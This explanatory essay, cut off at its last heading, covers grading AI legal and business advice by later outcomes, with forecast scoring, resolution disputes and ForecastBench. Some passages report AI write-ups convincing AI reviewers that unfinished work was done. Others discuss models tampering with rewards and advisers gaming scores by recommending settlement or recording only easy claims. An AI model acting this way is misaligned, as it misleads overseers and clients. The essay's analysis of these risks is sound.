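# Grading AI advice and forecasts by waiting for the outcome

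## How waiting can reveal what inspection cannot

Outcome-based grading means judging forecasts and advice by what happens afterwards. Somebody writes down the adviser's claim, waits for the event and compares the two. Meteorologists have graded rain forecasts this way for decades. The method now matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems give legal, medical and business advice that most users have no good way to judge when they read it. A memo on whether to go to court may look excellent when it arrives, but the verdict may come two years later.

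Waiting works only when an event eventually happens and can be connected to the advice. We can see what waiting can add by starting with an older question from economics about when a buyer can tell whether a purchase was any good.

### Search, experience and credence

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted the qualities of goods by when a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge a search attribute, such as the cut of a jacket, before they pay, and an experience attribute, such as the taste of a wine, only after use. (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) also use clothes and wine as examples in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.) In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence attributes, which buyers cannot judge reliably even after use. Car repair is the usual example. The customer pays and the engine runs again, but the customer still doesn't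 know whether the old part needed replacing.

*Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) describes a customer who can usually tell afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. For example, a car won't start if the repair was too small, but it runs perfectly well whether the repair was adequate or excessive.

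Even a visible failure may not be the expert's fault. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that a wisdom tooth may begin to hurt though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist left out necessary treatment.

People mostly detect overselling by looking at many cases together. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The gap doesn't prove overselling, since doctors' families may be healthier or may like surgery less, but it is a clue that no patient could have got from a single operation, however long they waited.

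Whether a quality counts as a credence quality also depends on who judges it and when. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is really necessary. Ang (2011), in *The impact of the passage of time on consumer evaluation*, defines credence qualities as those that a buyer cannot determine immediately after use. This definition allows for some of them to become clear later, which outcome-based grading relies on.

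### Why reading the advice is often not enough

Much expert-level AI output is a credence good for the person who asked for it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) makes the point that consumers who use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, as their main source of expertise cannot adequately evaluate that expertise. Some parts of the output are still easy to check, such as whether a judgment cited in a legal memo exists. But a reader can't easily check whether 70% is a sensible estimate of the chance of winning, unless they are a litigator with access to the case file.

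People know they ought to check AI answers, and some do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model gives them, about half said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. These are self-reports, so people probably check less often than they say. Those who checked selectively decided partly by whether an answer felt strange, which is a poor way to catch fluent mistakes. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined Reddit users with real legal problems. A minority compared several models, and some took the AI's guidance to an online community before acting. But some acted on AI legal advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them.

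Explanations don't necessarily help people check an AI's work. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave people the full source text, retrieved passages, or an explanation written by a language model to help them judge whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly. The explanations let participants judge quickly but made them less likely to detect errors.

Having a second AI review the work runs into similar trouble. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes long, difficult projects that seemed to be going well until it later turned out that much less had worked than it seemed. AI reviewers helped, but write-ups by the AIs that had done the work sometimes convinced them that unfinished work was finished. Greenblatt acknowledges that this is mostly his own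 experience with two Anthropic models of that period, on unusually hard tasks. Still, it is a fairly direct report of the gap that waiting exposes between how work looks on delivery and how well it holds up.

### A lawsuit, a forecast and a piece of advice

Suppose a company has sued a supplier for $1 million, and the supplier offers $400,000 to settle. The company asks an AI system what to do. The AI tells it to refuse, because it has a 70% chance of winning the full amount at trial, and the trial will cost $100,000 whether it wins or loses. The expected value of going to trial, meaning the average result over many such cases, is

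0.7 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 = $600,000.

That is more than the $400,000 offer, so the company refuses it, goes to trial and loses. It is now down $100,000, when it would have been up $400,000 if it had accepted.

The AI gave the company a forecast, "There is a 70% chance of winning," and advice, "Refuse the settlement," which need different tests. The advice depends on the forecast, but also on the size of the offer, the cost of the trial and how much risk the company can bear. If the offer had been $650,000, the same forecast would have supported the opposite advice. And a company that would go bankrupt over a $100,000 loss might reasonably settle even at the original offer.

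The advice can also be right when the forecast behind it is inaccurate. Going to trial beats the $400,000 offer, on average, whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. If a sound reading of the evidence would have put that chance at 55%, the AI's forecast of 70% was 15 points too high, but the advice was still right because the expected value of trial would have been $450,000. If the forecast had been 25 points too high, the advice would have been wrong. A verdict is direct evidence about the forecast, but using it to judge the advice requires this kind of arithmetic.

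### The method and what it needs

Grading by outcome takes five steps.

1. Record the claim when the adviser makes it: the probability, the exact question, the recommended action and the date by which an outcome still counts.
2. Wait. The time between the advice and the outcome is the lag, and for a lawsuit it can run to years.
3. Resolve the claim, which means deciding by stated criteria what happened. The person, dataset or model that decides is the resolver. Here it could be a clerk who reads the court's judgment.
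4. Score it, by turning the distance between the stated probability and the actual result into a number.
5. Use the score to choose between advisers, to pay them, or to train a model to give better advice.

The last step is the one that can change how advisers behave, and Erlei's experiments give some reason to think that tying consequences to outcomes matters. In each round, four experts competed for four consumers. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert could tell which. The expert picked either a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems or an expensive one that fixed both. One rule let consumers verify which treatment they had been given, and another made the expert liable for solving the problem. When humans played both sides, liability made the market more efficient, but verifying the treatment did not. When language models played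 both sides, they completed no transactions without liability.

In this game, though, the result comes at once and the costly treatment always works, so an honest expert is never held liable for bad luck. Advice outside the laboratory is rarely this simple, and the method depends on four conditions that the game largely builds in.

Waiting can test advice only if somebody observes the outcome, and following the advice can prevent that outcome from happening. If the company had accepted the $400,000 settlement, there would have been no verdict, and nobody would have learned whether it would have won.

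The outcome also has to arrive in time to matter. A verdict after two years comes too late to help with this lawsuit, and by then the developer may have replaced the model being graded. The grade can still be useful if the newer model resembles the old one, or if the company wants to know whether to trust that developer's products at all. How well an old grade applies to a new system probably varies.

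The grader also has to be able to trace the outcome to the advice. If the company lost because its lawyers missed a filing deadline or the main witness moved abroad, the loss wouldn't clearly count against the 70% forecast. Conversely, a talented trial lawyer might win a case that the AI should have told the company to settle.

Finally, the adviser must not be able to game the grading. An adviser that loses points for every lost trial can protect its score by recommending settlement, because a settled case never produces a verdict. If training rewards a model for a record without losses, it may produce cautious advice that leaves nothing to grade, even if nobody intends this. Greenblatt raises a more alarming version in the Redwood essay, where models that learn to pursue apparent success over longer and longer periods end up tampering with rewards that people set in retrospect. That worry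 is about future systems, but even a model without great capability could learn to favor settlement if the score is badly designed.

### What the lost case shows

The company followed the AI's advice and ended up half a million dollars worse off than if it had settled, but the advice may still have been good. If the 70% estimate of its chance of winning was sound, about three in ten companies in this position would lose after taking good advice.

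Baron and Hershey (1988) explain why by separating what only the decision maker knew at the time, what only a later evaluator knows, and what both know. Only the evaluator knows the verdict. Nobody could have used it when the company was deciding, so it plays no direct part in whether the decision was good. It may play an indirect part, because if the evaluator can't see what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence that the decision maker knew too little.

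Numbers make the size of that evidence clearer. Say the board was 80% confident that the AI's figure was sound, and gave the other 20% to the possibility that the AI had misread the case and the real chance of winning was 40%, which would make the advice bad. A loss has a probability of 30% on the sound reading and 60% on the misreading. By Bayes' rule, the board's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.67.

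So the board should trust the AI somewhat less, but still think the advice was more likely good than bad. A win would have raised the board's confidence to about 88%, which isn't strong confirmation either.

A single outcome can still be strong evidence against a claim that gave it almost no chance. If the AI had claimed a 99% chance of winning, the same calculation would take the board from 80% confidence to about 6%. A judgment may also give the reason for the result. If the court threw the case out because the company had sued after the legal time limit, and the dates were in the documents that the AI had read, then the company has found an actual mistake. But the evidence of that mistake is the reason for the loss, which somebody could in principle have found on the first day by reading carefully.

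Waiting mostly reveals the quality of an adviser's record, and seldom that of a single answer. If an AI gives a company a 70% chance of winning each of ten unrelated cases, the company should win about seven if the AI's figures are sound, and about four if the real chance is 40% each time. A company that judges the adviser sound after six or more wins will misjudge a sound adviser about 15% of the time and an unsound one about 17% of the time. With fifty cases and a threshold of 28 wins, both errors drop below 2%. The cases need to be unrelated because fifty claims that all depend on one disputed clause may be won or lost together, and they would then be little more informative than one.

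This is also how the Swiss comparison got around the limits of a single operation, and it restricts who can use the method in practice. A developer or a large insurer may see hundreds of comparable cases, but a family with one lawsuit will have to rely on someone else's record.

### Hard to check now, and hard to check ever

A lot of AI output that seems impossible to evaluate can be evaluated later, once the outcome is known. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that to measure whether people are getting better at supervising AI, researchers want tasks that come from the real world, are too difficult for humans to judge directly, and have some ground truth to compare against. Real and difficult tasks usually lack the ground truth. Forecasts partly solve this problem, since a question about next year's trial is real and difficult today and will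 have an answer later. A business strategy can also be partly graded this way, by checking whether the sales it predicted happened.

Other claims have no such date. Suppose the AI had also written in its memo that the contract, properly read, favours the company. The verdict shows how one court read the contract, and an appeal would show how another did, but lawyers can still disagree with both. Or suppose the AI had called the lawsuit worth bringing as a matter of principle. No event settles that, so a grader has to rely on argument or expert judgment.

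A single document often contains both kinds of claim, so it makes more sense to sort claims than whole memos. The distinction also matters for where AI output is likely to stay unreliable. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems in the Redwood essay would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like the ones it describes. But Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can verify the result, and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Outcomes will eventually show whether some of that work was right, but many conceptual questions, such as whether a line of research rests on a sound idea, may still be in dispute after two more years.

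## Writing advice down so that events can settle it

To grade a forecast like "There is a 70% chance of winning" without dispute, somebody has to define "winning" before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose the court awards the company $600,000 of the $1 million it asked for, or awards all of it and an appeal court then overturns the award. One grader could reasonably call the forecast right and another could reasonably call it wrong.

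### What to fix in advance

A gradable forecast needs an exact event, a deadline, a named source for determining the outcome, a rule for unclear cases, and a dated probability.

The deadline affects the probability. If the question is whether the company will win by the end of 2029, and the court hasn't ruled by then, the answer is "no", and a forecast that favored the company scores worse because the court was slow. An AI that gives the company a 70% chance of winning once the court rules, but sees a 10% chance of no ruling by the deadline, should therefore answer 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. Alternatively, the question can be void if no ruling comes in time, and then the AI should answer 70%.

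The date on the probability matters because evidence keeps arriving. It's much easier to give a good forecast the day before the verdict than two years earlier. The log should also include which version of the model gave the probability and which documents it had.

Unclear cases are the hardest part to plan for. The best data on them come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) compared 1,634 contracts whose resolution was formally disputed with similar undisputed contracts. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. Contracts with a clause for edge cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, probably because people write such clauses when they expect trouble.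 Among contracts with such a clause, those that covered more contingencies were disputed less often. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better drafting prevents disputes.

Careful drafting probably can't prevent every dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The best model sorted 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues think most disputes come from messy events and conflicting reports, which nobody can predict from the rules. So it makes sense to also name a person who will decide anything the rules don't cover.

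### Three questions from one lawsuit

If the AI advised the company on 1 March 2027, the record might contain these questions.

1. Will the trial court award the company the full $1 million by 31 December 2029? The AI says 70%. The court's published judgment decides, and the question is void if the case settles or no judgment arrives in time.
2. Will the company's legal costs up to the judgment stay below $300,000? The AI says 95%. The lawyers' invoices decide, and the question is void if there is no judgment.
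3. If the trial court awards the full $1 million, will the award still stand in full on 31 December 2031? The AI says 85%. The appeal court's records decide, and an order for a new trial counts as "no".

The original memo contained only the first probability, so the company would have to ask for the other two.

The first question doesn't account for partial victories. An award of $600,000 would count as a "no", even though the company would keep $500,000 after costs, more than the $400,000 it turned down.

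The second question uses $300,000 because, with a 70% chance of winning $1 million, going to trial beats the settlement only if the trial costs less than that. The question leaves out the months that managers spend on the case. The company also partly controls the answer, since it can save money by hiring cheaper lawyers, which may make it more likely to lose.

The appeal matters because the company gets the money only if the award survives. Ignoring the cost of the appeal, refusing the settlement is right if the award has more than about a 71% chance of surviving, because 0.7 × 0.714 × $1,000,000 − $100,000 ≈ $400,000. The question doesn't cover whether the supplier can pay. It is also void in our example because the company lost at trial. If the company then appealed and won, none of the three questions would cover that win.

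The log also needs the recommendation and the $400,000 offer, or nobody can use these answers to judge the advice.

### How vague wording escapes a grade

Most advice comes in words rather than numbers. "The company has a strong case and could well win" is consistent with both victory and defeat, because "could" allows for either. Readers also have to guess what probability the words mean. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success." The general who wrote the report meant about 30%, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging.

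One possible fix is to have readers translate the words into numbers afterwards. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* examines a study that did this and finds that the readers' numbers correlated strongly with their own forecasts. A grade based on such numbers therefore partly measures the readers' judgment.

Grading a forecast works better if the adviser writes down its probability as a number at the time. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian government unit where fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa did this. In internal drafts, they attached a number from 0 to 10 to their forecasts, so "very unlikely" might get a 1 and "almost certain" a 9. The finished reports did not include the numbers. Mandel and Barnes collected 3,881 judgments from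 March 2005 to December 2011, and two outside experts determined what had happened in each case. The experts agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded.

The 1,514 forecasts that Mandel and Barnes analysed were very good. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.074, where lower is better. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. If anything, the analysts were too cautious, since the correction that fitted best raised their 75% forecasts to 90%.

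But those 1,514 forecasts were only 39% of the judgments. A quarter of the 3,881 were explanations of past or current events, and another 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". That left 2,315 plain forecasts. Of these, 372 had no number because the analysts had used words like "might", which were too vague to translate. Another 381 had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the forecast was imprecise and later evidence was mixed. Mandel and Barnes dropped the last 48 for other reasons, such as team authorship. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, started with 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports and could code only 2,013 of them. These analysts were professionals who tried to be specific, so forecasts in ordinary business memos would probably be even harder to score.

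### Who decides what happened

Even a well-written question needs a resolver. The main options are a public dataset, a group of people, and a language model that reads later news.

People argue least about questions that a dataset settles. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that traders disputed 0.08% of the Polymarket contracts that an automated price feed settled, 0.15% of those that relied on a sports official, and 1.01% of those that named no identifiable source. The usual problem with a dataset is that the number never appears. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert check 100 questions by hand, and three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one, and the sources for the other two didn't publish the required figures.

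Groups of people can settle questions that no dataset covers. On Polymarket, somebody puts down a deposit and proposes an outcome, which stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone does, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote, with more votes for those who have staked more tokens. Traders challenged about one in 320 of the contracts whose dispute history was recorded, but the challenged contracts carried 8.6% of the trading volume. Many challenges are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early.

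The worse failures happen in the vote itself. Voters may hold contracts that pay out if they vote a certain way, and a few people may hold most of the votes. In June 2026, traders were arguing over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that nine token holders controlled half the voting power.

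The answer to a forecasting question can depend on whether its deadline applies to an event or to the event's disclosure. A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1. The contract resolved to "No" twice, and traders challenged both resolutions. In the final vote, 98.6% of the voting power backed "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market despite backlash*. Some token holders defended the result because the announcement came after the deadline, as Protos reported in *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*.

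That seems like the wrong answer to a question about whether the company would sell. A question writer can make such disputes less likely by setting one deadline for the event and a later one for evidence of it. The same problem could arise in our lawsuit example if a judge signed the judgment on 30 December and the court published it in January.

Language models are cheaper than people, but they make more mistakes than the low dispute rates above might suggest. The two rates aren't really comparable, since people sometimes dispute correct answers and leave errors undisputed. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents that searched the web, plus a fourth when the three disagreed. The system made four mistakes on the 100 questions the expert checked, for an estimated error rate of 4.9% (plausible range 1.6% to 9.8%).

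The typical failure is to treat a lack of news reports as proof that nothing happened. This is fine for a US attack on Greenland, which everybody would hear about. But one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. Answering it requires searching a database, and the agents got it wrong after finding no news reports. They could make the same mistake with an appeal that was quietly withdrawn.

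Adding more models helps only a little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three fairly small models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, using the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a weighted vote of all three was right 83.4%. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, because models switched away from correct answers when others argued confidently for wrong ones. But on the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. This suggests letting models settle the questions they agree on and leaving the rest to people.

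Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 harder cases, all markets that traders had disputed. The best model agreed with the token holders' final vote 89.6% of the time, but the token holders can be wrong. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better, though they still can't check a figure that nobody has published.

### Choosing what goes on record

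An adviser who chooses which claims to record can look better than it is. Suppose a legal AI makes routine claims, such as "the court won't throw this case out at the first hearing", which come true 95% of the time, and contested claims, like those in our lawsuit, which come true 70% of the time. Even if the AI gives the right probability every time, its average Brier score will be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the routine claims and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the contested ones. Recording only the routine claims can therefore make its record look more than four times better. A worse adviser who says 85% on the routine claims would score 0.0575 on them, and would still appear to beat an honest adviser who takes on the hard cases.

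An adviser could fill a record with claims that are easy to get right. For example, Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, the plan almost never happens within three months.

Selection can also happen without any intent to deceive, and the Canadian study helps show how much it matters. When Mandel and Barnes put the ambiguous outcomes back in with partial scores, the average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they instead put back the forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still good. The follow-up study also found no evidence that the forecasts did well mainly because the topics were easy. So selection probably doesn't account for the analysts' accuracy, but neither check covers the explanations and conditional forecasts that made up 40% of the original judgments.

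Advice is mostly conditional, as in "if you refuse the settlement, you will probably do better." In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. But in a test about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional ones. A strong record on the questions easiest to resolve may not carry over to the advice a client wants.

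The remedy for selection is to have someone other than the adviser set the questions before anyone knows the outcomes, and to log every answer. Ongoing tests of AI forecasters, such as ForecastBench, come with their own questions. Refusals need a rule too, or an adviser can skip the hard questions. Counting a missing answer as a forecast of 50%, as Mandel and Barnes did with vague forecasts, removes most of the benefit of skipping.

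Writing and resolving forecasting questions takes a lot of work. The system that Bosse and colleagues built drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after filtering out weak and duplicate ones. Outside forecasters who reviewed a sample of these accepted only about three quarters and rejected most of the others as trivial or uninteresting. Resolving a question carefully took a person 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so ten questions per legal memo would add more than two hours of work.

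Automation can reduce that work. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes questions from news articles, records the resolution criteria and screens each question for clarity and measurability. But some automated systems reintroduce selection when they resolve the questions. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), for instance, discards questions that its resolver can't settle with high confidence.

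It is also hard to keep the questions relevant. An outsider can easily ask an AI about elections and interest rates, but needs the case file to write a good question about our company's contract. Usually only the company, its lawyers and the AI can see that file, and each may have reasons to prefer an easy question.

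## Scoring resolved forecasts

The company has lost a court case that the AI gave it a 70% chance of winning. The next step is to turn the forecast and the outcome into a numerical score.

On the Brier score, where lower is better, the AI gets (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If the company had won, the AI would have scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The AI gave a 30% probability to a loss, and a loss happened, so its score is ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20. If the result had been a win, its score would have been ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

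The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most when a confident forecaster is wrong. If the AI had said 99% instead of 70%, its Brier score after the loss would have been 0.98, twice as bad as 0.49. Its log score would have been −4.61, almost four times as bad as −1.20. If it had said 100%, its Brier score would have been 1, but its log score would have been minus infinity, and its average log score would have stayed there however well it did later. A grader who uses the log score has to decide beforehand how to handle forecasts of 0% and 100%.

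### Why honest forecasts score best

Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best when they report the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of winning is p but reports f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (f − p)², is zero if f = p and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast gives the lowest expected score. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the expected score, and one that is off by 20 adds 0.04.

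The expected log score is p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). Its slope, p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero only at f = p, so forecasters also get their best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the grader used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports f would expect an error of 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3f = 0.7 − 0.4f. This falls as f rises, so the forecaster would do best by reporting 100%.

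It's easy to mistake an improper score for a proper one. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Always forecasting 50% scores 50%, perfect foresight scores 100%, and our lawsuit forecast scores 30%. They wrote that the index was proper because the Brier score is. But on a single question the index is 100% minus the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which isn't a proper score, and Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March 2026. The mistake doesn't affect rankings, since the index puts forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

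### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score mixes up how well a forecaster did with how hard the questions were. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

To use the formula, a grader groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share of all events that happened. Uncertainty is the share of all events that happened multiplied by one minus that share.

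"Resolution" doesn't mean deciding what happened here. In Murphy's formula it measures how well a forecaster separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

Suppose three advisers forecast the same 100 lawsuits, and the companies win 50 of them.

| Adviser | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
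| Ben | 90% on 50 cases (40 won), 30% on the other 50 (10 won) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Cleo | 80% and 20% on the same two groups as Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help clients decide whether to settle, because 50% is exactly the point where going to trial and settling are worth the same in our settlement example. Ben's forecasts are less well calibrated, but Ben's clients would correctly go to trial in the first group and settle in the second. This is one reason *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that calibration can penalize useful forecasting.

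Ben's mistake is also easier to fix. Anyone with enough of his old forecasts can learn to read his "90%" as 80% and his "30%" as 20%, and the corrected forecasts get the same score as Cleo's. Relabelling can't help Ann, because she gave the same forecast for every case.

Uncertainty depends only on the events, and it is low for events that nearly always happen. An adviser who records only routine claims therefore gets a good raw score, so it's misleading to compare raw Brier scores from different sets of questions.

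### How many outcomes it takes to compare two forecasters

Suppose two AI systems forecast the same lawsuits, and one has a Brier score that is better by 0.01 on average. That is what it costs to be 10 points off every time. On individual cases the gap will vary a lot more, because sometimes the worse forecaster gets lucky. If the difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.15, then the standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.15/√n. The usual test asks for a difference of at least 1.96 standard errors, so

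n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860.

Even with 860 questions, a true gap of 0.01 would pass the test only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below 0.01 as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,770 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.02 that often takes only a quarter as many.

More questions are needed when they are correlated, because they partly repeat the same information. In 2024, for example, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. If the virus spread widely, most of the answers would be "yes", and if it didn't, most would be "no". A forecaster could therefore get most of the questions right by being right about the spread.

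The same would happen if our legal AI answered ten questions about each lawsuit. If the score differences within a lawsuit have a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. We would then need about 3,200 questions from 320 lawsuits, instead of 860 questions.

Metaculus proposed giving correlated questions less weight. Each question in a group of N logically related ones gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three related questions count as 1.5 and a group of 64 counts as about six. The formula is a rule of thumb. Applying it to an early leaderboard moved one bot from 13th place to 6th and another from 18th to 36th, even though the second bot had answered over 100 questions. The original ranking was therefore a poor guide to which bots forecast better, since a defensible change in the weights could alter it this much.

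### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with people. All its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, which rules out leakage.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts in July 2024 from 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. On a shared set of 200 questions, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public's had 0.121. The best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

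*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes two types of question. Every two weeks, a program writes 250 dataset questions by filling in templates from public data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. Another 250 are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two types.

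A new system has to wait 50 days before it joins the main leaderboard, because the institute found that a reliable estimate takes about that long. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, gave its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due to appear on 20 October. Some dataset questions run for up to ten years, so a system's first ranking is based on the ones that resolve within weeks.

New systems also answer different questions from old ones, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For a market question, it uses the market's Brier score as the difficulty and subtracts it from the forecaster's. Suppose a market had given the company in our lawsuit an 80% chance of winning. After the loss, the market's score would be 0.64, so the AI's adjusted score would be 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15. The adjusted score is negative because the AI's forecast was less wrong than the market's.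 Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the forecasters together.

In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, with an adjusted score of 0.081 against 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

It seems to have happened sooner. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.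 Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, since too little data can also produce one. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

### A human baseline from 2024

The main objections come from Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but anyone can check several of its points.

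One objection is that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed. The comparison is also indirect, because GPT-4.5 never answered a question that the superforecasters had answered. The difficulty adjustment has to link them through other models that shared questions with both. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also writes that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". "Largely alone" is at best half right. Karger and colleagues ran the exercise over nine days, and about halfway through they let the superforecasters see each other's forecasts and discuss every question. The point about updating is fair, since the superforecasters couldn't revise their forecasts in the following months as news came in, as they would for a client. But the AI systems can't revise theirs either,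 so this limits what we can learn about practice from the comparison more than it biases the result.

The small number of human answers may be a bigger problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, counts only 57 resolved market questions for the superforecasters, and these make up half of the overall human score. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on these questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, while Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions. The 0.0047 difference is much smaller than the width of the human interval, so we can't really tell from these data who is better on market questions.

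A forecaster's index score can also change while the forecasts stay the same. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* listed the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI at 75.8. By August, the same superforecaster forecasts scored 75.6. Dominus attributes the drop to harder questions in the pool that the institute uses to convert adjusted scores into the index. Anyone who compares index scores from different months may mistake such a drop for a change in skill.

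The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should help with most of these problems. It doesn't seem to have published results by early December, and in November Alexander was still citing the July post.

Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would just reset the clock, and would prefer a live contest on questions from real decision makers. The current questions are certainly very different from those people usually seek advice on. One market question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Dominus finds that on half of the market questions, the market had already put the probability within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

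### Copying the market price

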